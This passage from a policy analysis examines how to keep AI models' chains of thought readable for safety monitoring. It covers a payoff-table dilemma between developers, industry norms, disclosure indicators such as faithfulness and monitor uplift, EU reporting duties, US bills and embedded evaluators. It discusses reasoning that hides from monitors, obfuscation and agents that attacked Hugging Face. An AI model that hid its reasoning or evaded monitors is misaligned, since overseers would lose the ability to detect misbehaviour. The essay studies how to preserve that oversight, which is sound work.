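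Bathaee's objection to transparency rules would hold against a rule requiring every model's internal workings to be interpretable. But a lender can calculate error rates and show how different data would have changed a result by running the model, even if it does not understand how the model works. Start-ups can therefore comply without solving interpretability. This also means that these duties encourage testing more than they encourage building interpretable models.

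## Proposals to keep chains of thought readable

Laws on explaining decisions do little to keep a language model's reasoning readable. Yet Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. Every developer benefits if monitors catch such attacks early, but a developer that pays to keep its model readable may lose business to one that does not.

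### A dilemma for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose between a readable design and a cheaper, less readable one. The figures are invented and cover one year:

- The cheaper design saves its developer $40m.
- A developer that switches alone takes $50m of business from its rival.
- Each switch costs both developers $60m in expected losses, because a serious accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

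| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$110m, B: +$30m |
| A switches | A: +$30m, B: −$110m | A: −$80m, B: −$80m |

Whatever B does, A is $30m better off switching, and the same is true for B. Both switch and lose $80m each, although they could have stayed at zero. In general, a developer switches when

saving + business at stake > its own share of the harm.

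The remedy depends on the size of the saving. Suppose each switch also does $200m of harm to people outside the two companies.

| Saving from the cheaper design | What the developers do | What would keep their models readable |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10m | Both stay readable | Nothing more |
| $10m to $120m | Both switch and end up worse off | An agreement that each can check |
| $120m to $320m | Both switch and end up better off | A law, because most of the harm falls on outsiders |
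| Over $320m | Both switch | A law, but one that costs more than the harm it prevents |

Delaney, Guest and Araujo make a similar argument, without the numbers, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They call the overall burden of keeping a model's reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". They discuss voluntary agreements between companies, domestic rules and international agreements, and say the choice depends on how this tax compares with the benefit to society. OpenAI uses the same phrase more narrowly, for the extra computation a smaller model needs to match a larger one that is harder to monitor.

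Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will lose by keeping reasoning readable. In the September 2026 study, looping saved 7% to 18% in training, which a large company could give up. But when the institute's researchers informally asked technical AI safety experts about reasoning without text, the median guess was a tenfold gain in efficiency by the time AI reaches general human-level ability, though the guesses varied enormously. If the tenfold figure is even roughly right, a voluntary agreement would probably collapse.

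Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that would be useful however large the tax turns out to be. They propose that developers publish monitorability results with each model, governments prepare ways to verify compliance with future rules, and outside researchers work on ways to monitor models that do not reason in text.

### The industry's own norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which the largest American developers belong, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability that recommends four norms:

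1. Develop standard tests of monitorability, and report the results when releasing a model.
2. All else equal, do not train chains of thought to "look nice".
3. All else equal, prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight.
4. Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

Under the last norm, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. For example, rewarding a model for good reasoning steps could improve safety even though it means training the chain of thought.

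The "all else equal" caveat is sensible, but it does not resolve the dilemma, since a developer switches because the other design is cheaper or better. OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, released GPT-6 Astra about seven months later and could defend the release under these norms by pointing to Astra's greater ability.

The Forum also declines to recommend publishing chains of thought, because public attention might push developers to tidy them up. In 2024, OpenAI gave a similar reason for hiding its models' reasoning.

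### Five indicators and an audit

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented an earlier version of the indicator proposal at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026. They asked developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and to report four indicators. After Astra's release, Davies and Bearman also asked for details of the architecture, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. They now count access and architecture together as the first of five indicators. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October and gave all three the same marks.

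| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Mark for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders only | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
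| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

Faithfulness has to be tested in several ways because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. One test checks whether the text mentions a hint the model used, as in the Ouro experiments. Altering parts of the text shows whether the model was relying on them. If the model does worse when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

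Uplift is a simpler measure of how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% from actions and reasoning together, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A later fall to five points could mean that the reasoning had become uninformative, or that monitors had become better at judging actions.

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their audit supports a weaker conclusion, since a partial mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of with the model, or released summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for example, rates legibility as the proposal recommends but does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Companies may be able to meet the easier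 part of an indicator without being able or willing to meet the rest.

Still, the companies have volunteered some unwelcome results. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its chain of thought remained legible and showed no spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview.

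Davies and Bearman's proposal lets developers choose their own tests, so that they can use the best current methods and have no fixed test to game. But outsiders then struggle to compare developers, and a developer whose scores are falling could switch to an easier test. Requiring results from both the old and the new test for one release would make such a switch visible.

The indicators also leave out some causes of unreadable reasoning. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures on five criteria, including how much each would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it. They call training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but disclosing it scored only 12 out of 25 because the information is commercially sensitive and outsiders cannot verify it. They do recommend comparing faithfulness before and after training, which would expose some of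 the effects of that pressure.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will reassure each developer that its rivals are keeping their models readable. In the payoff table, reassurance is not enough, because A gains $30m by switching even if it is sure that B won't. Disclosure helps if somebody reacts to it. If B would respond by switching too, A would gain $30m a year until B caught up and lose $80m a year afterwards, so frequent reports would make switching less attractive. Customers or regulators could also react. Astra is a discouraging precedent, because OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability and then released the model despite criticism that included questions from a US senator. Davies and Bearman accept that reputation alone may not be enough.

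### Verified reports on architecture

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report how much reasoning their designs allow without readable text. It suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah defined formally in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). An independent evaluator would verify the figures, perhaps without seeing the architecture, because interviews with employees and a channel for them to report false claims might be enough.

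The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it. Redwood Research also wants to know whether a company's agents exchange internal states instead of text, which depth does not fully measure.

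Redwood Research suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with published weights, with both depths calculated the same way. Outsiders would have learned more from such a figure than from OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability about every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. Finally, each company would state in a published policy which designs might make reasoning harder to monitor, what evidence would show that a particular design does not, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. It would also indicate roughly how much it invests in such designs, for example as a share of its research computing.

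Such a policy would make a company's motives easier to judge. If the company had said in advance how large a performance gain would justify a loss of readability, outsiders could compare its later decisions with that statement. But a company could meet the request with a policy that accepts almost any loss.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whose essay Davies and Bearman summarise, would require any developer departing from written reasoning to show that the model had not become harder to monitor. They also suggest that regulation might protect transparent architectures. O'Keefe and Winter go further and argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Applied strictly, that principle would have ruled out Astra. It might rule out most improved models too, if OpenAI is right that making a base model better at prediction also helps it reason without writing.

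### What developers must tell the European Union

None of these proposals is binding. The nearest thing to a legal duty is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply by other means, and that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission could begin enforcement, including demands for information and access to models. Several American developers signed the code, but xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

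A developer that signed the chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Several of the required contents bear on readable reasoning:

- a high-level description of the architecture and training, and how they differ from those of the developer's other models
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
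- the safety measures in place and their limitations, for example if training against bad behaviour has made that behaviour harder to spot
- any material change in the risk landscape, with "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" among the examples of relevant information

Novel architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency are another example of a change to report. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but the developer must first send an interim report that includes the justification and the material changes, including any decline in legibility.

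These terms are stronger than those of any voluntary proposal, but the duty has gaps. Legibility is only an example, with no test or minimum score. A model like Astra writes readable text but leaves out more of its reasoning, and a developer could argue that its chain of thought is as legible as before. That argument would be weak, because the passage covers information relevant to the effectiveness of safety measures, and signatories are supposed to interpret the code in light of its purpose. The report is also due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer could use a prototype internally for some time without reporting on it. The developer may also send the report through a secure channel, so the public may never learn what it contains.

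The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not require developers to keep chains of thought readable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several possible safety measures, alongside filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. A developer can report that its model's reasoning has become harder to read and still sell the model if it can justify the remaining risk.

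### The American bills

In September 2026 a coalition of American organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

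| Proposal | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and liability for models' unintended actions |

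Despite its name, the MONITOR Act is mainly a licensing scheme. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision specifically about readable reasoning in any of the three bills. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, since it would let a federal agency require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The agency might decide that this requires a readable chain of thought, but a developer could reply that it meets the requirement by monitoring the model's actions instead. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

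Not all companies oppose such rules. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included independent audits and incident reporting. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for third-party reviews. A rule that binds every developer puts OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than one it adopts alone.

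The liability provision could change the two developers' decision even though it doesn't mention chains of thought. If a developer that switched had to pay for the $200m of harm to outsiders, it would end up $170m worse off. But less readable reasoning makes harm harder to prove. If victims could prove only a tenth of that harm, the developer would expect to pay $20m and would still gain $10m by switching. Liability would need a presumption of fault, or a duty to keep records, to work here.

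### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already have more access than the public reports provide. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

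An embedded evaluator could check whether a summary matches the full chain of thought, whether monitors cover all the work the company says they cover, and whether staff knew that a design would make reasoning less readable. Davies and Bearman want such evaluators to repeat their audit. However, evaluators most need to know about a model's architecture, which is also what companies most want to keep confidential. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks.

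Redactions do less damage if the evaluator can say whether they affect its conclusions, as METR did in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Delays matter because a finding published three months late may concern a model the company has already replaced.

The agreements are voluntary, and a company that chooses its evaluators and sets their scope can pick more lenient evaluators or a narrower scope next time. That may soon be harder, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

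### How the measures affect the four incentives

| Measure | Legal liability | Adversaries | Trade secrets | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's norms | Test results may become evidence | Raw reasoning stays private | Raw reasoning stays private | Exceptions leave plenty of room |
| Published indicators | Claimants can quote a bad score | Detailed results could help attackers | Little exposure from scores alone | The company cannot deny knowing of a decline |
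| Verified architecture reports | A design choice becomes easier to prove | Little risk | Some exposure | The company has to state its trade-offs |
| EU Model Report | Officials hold a record | Only officials need see it | Confidentiality rules apply | The company has to justify the risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders could become witnesses | Few people have access | Redactions limit exposure | Outsiders know what the company knew |

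The measures address concerns about adversaries and trade secrets fairly well, because a company can restrict sensitive details to a few people. It can publish a monitor's detection rate without revealing which tricks defeated the monitor, and an evaluator can confirm a model's depth without describing its design.

Liability is a harder problem, because after California's lawsuit a developer may prefer to measure less. Requiring tests on a fixed schedule would remove that choice. Legislators could also protect developers' detailed results, as American credit law protects lenders' self-tests, while keeping the headline scores public.

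A company keeps deniability as long as it controls either what it measures or who learns the result. Under the Forum's norms, it controls both. With published indicators, it still chooses the tests, and under the EU code, it is the first to judge whether a change is material. An embedded evaluator with access to internal messages could discover that staff had decided not to run a test, which published scores would not show.

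### Secrets, outsiders and uninformative text

Even limited disclosure helps rivals. If they learn that a leading developer uses a certain kind of loop, they know which experiments to try first, without seeing any code. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would expose some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. The argument is convincing for a depth figure, which reveals little about how to build the model, but less so for a full architectural description, since an evaluator could read that without publishing it.

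Developers outside an agreement could take business from those inside it. A country's law would prevent this only among companies that sell there, so Delaney and colleagues also consider international agreements. Compliance may be easier to verify for models with published weights, including many Chinese models, than for closed models, whose developers would have to let inspectors in.

A temporary agreement could make matters worse. If developers avoided latent reasoning for several years and then all adopted it at once, they would apply far more computing power to it than they have today. Capabilities might jump just as the usual way of monitoring models failed. Continuing to research small latent-reasoning models and sharing the results would reduce that danger without putting such models into products.

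A more basic objection is that chains of thought may not deserve this much protection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. This objection is weaker when applied to monitoring, which can catch misbehaviour even when the record is incomplete.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher calls a move to latent reasoning probably the most worrying threat. But a rule about architecture would not stop training or better base models from making the text less informative. If a law required a chain of thought or a minimum legibility score, developers could comply with clear text that revealed little. Uplift is a better measure for such a law, because clear text that leaves out misbehaviour does not help a monitor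 detect it. If uplift stayed close to zero despite attempts to restore it, developers would do better to spend the money on reading internal states and watching actions.
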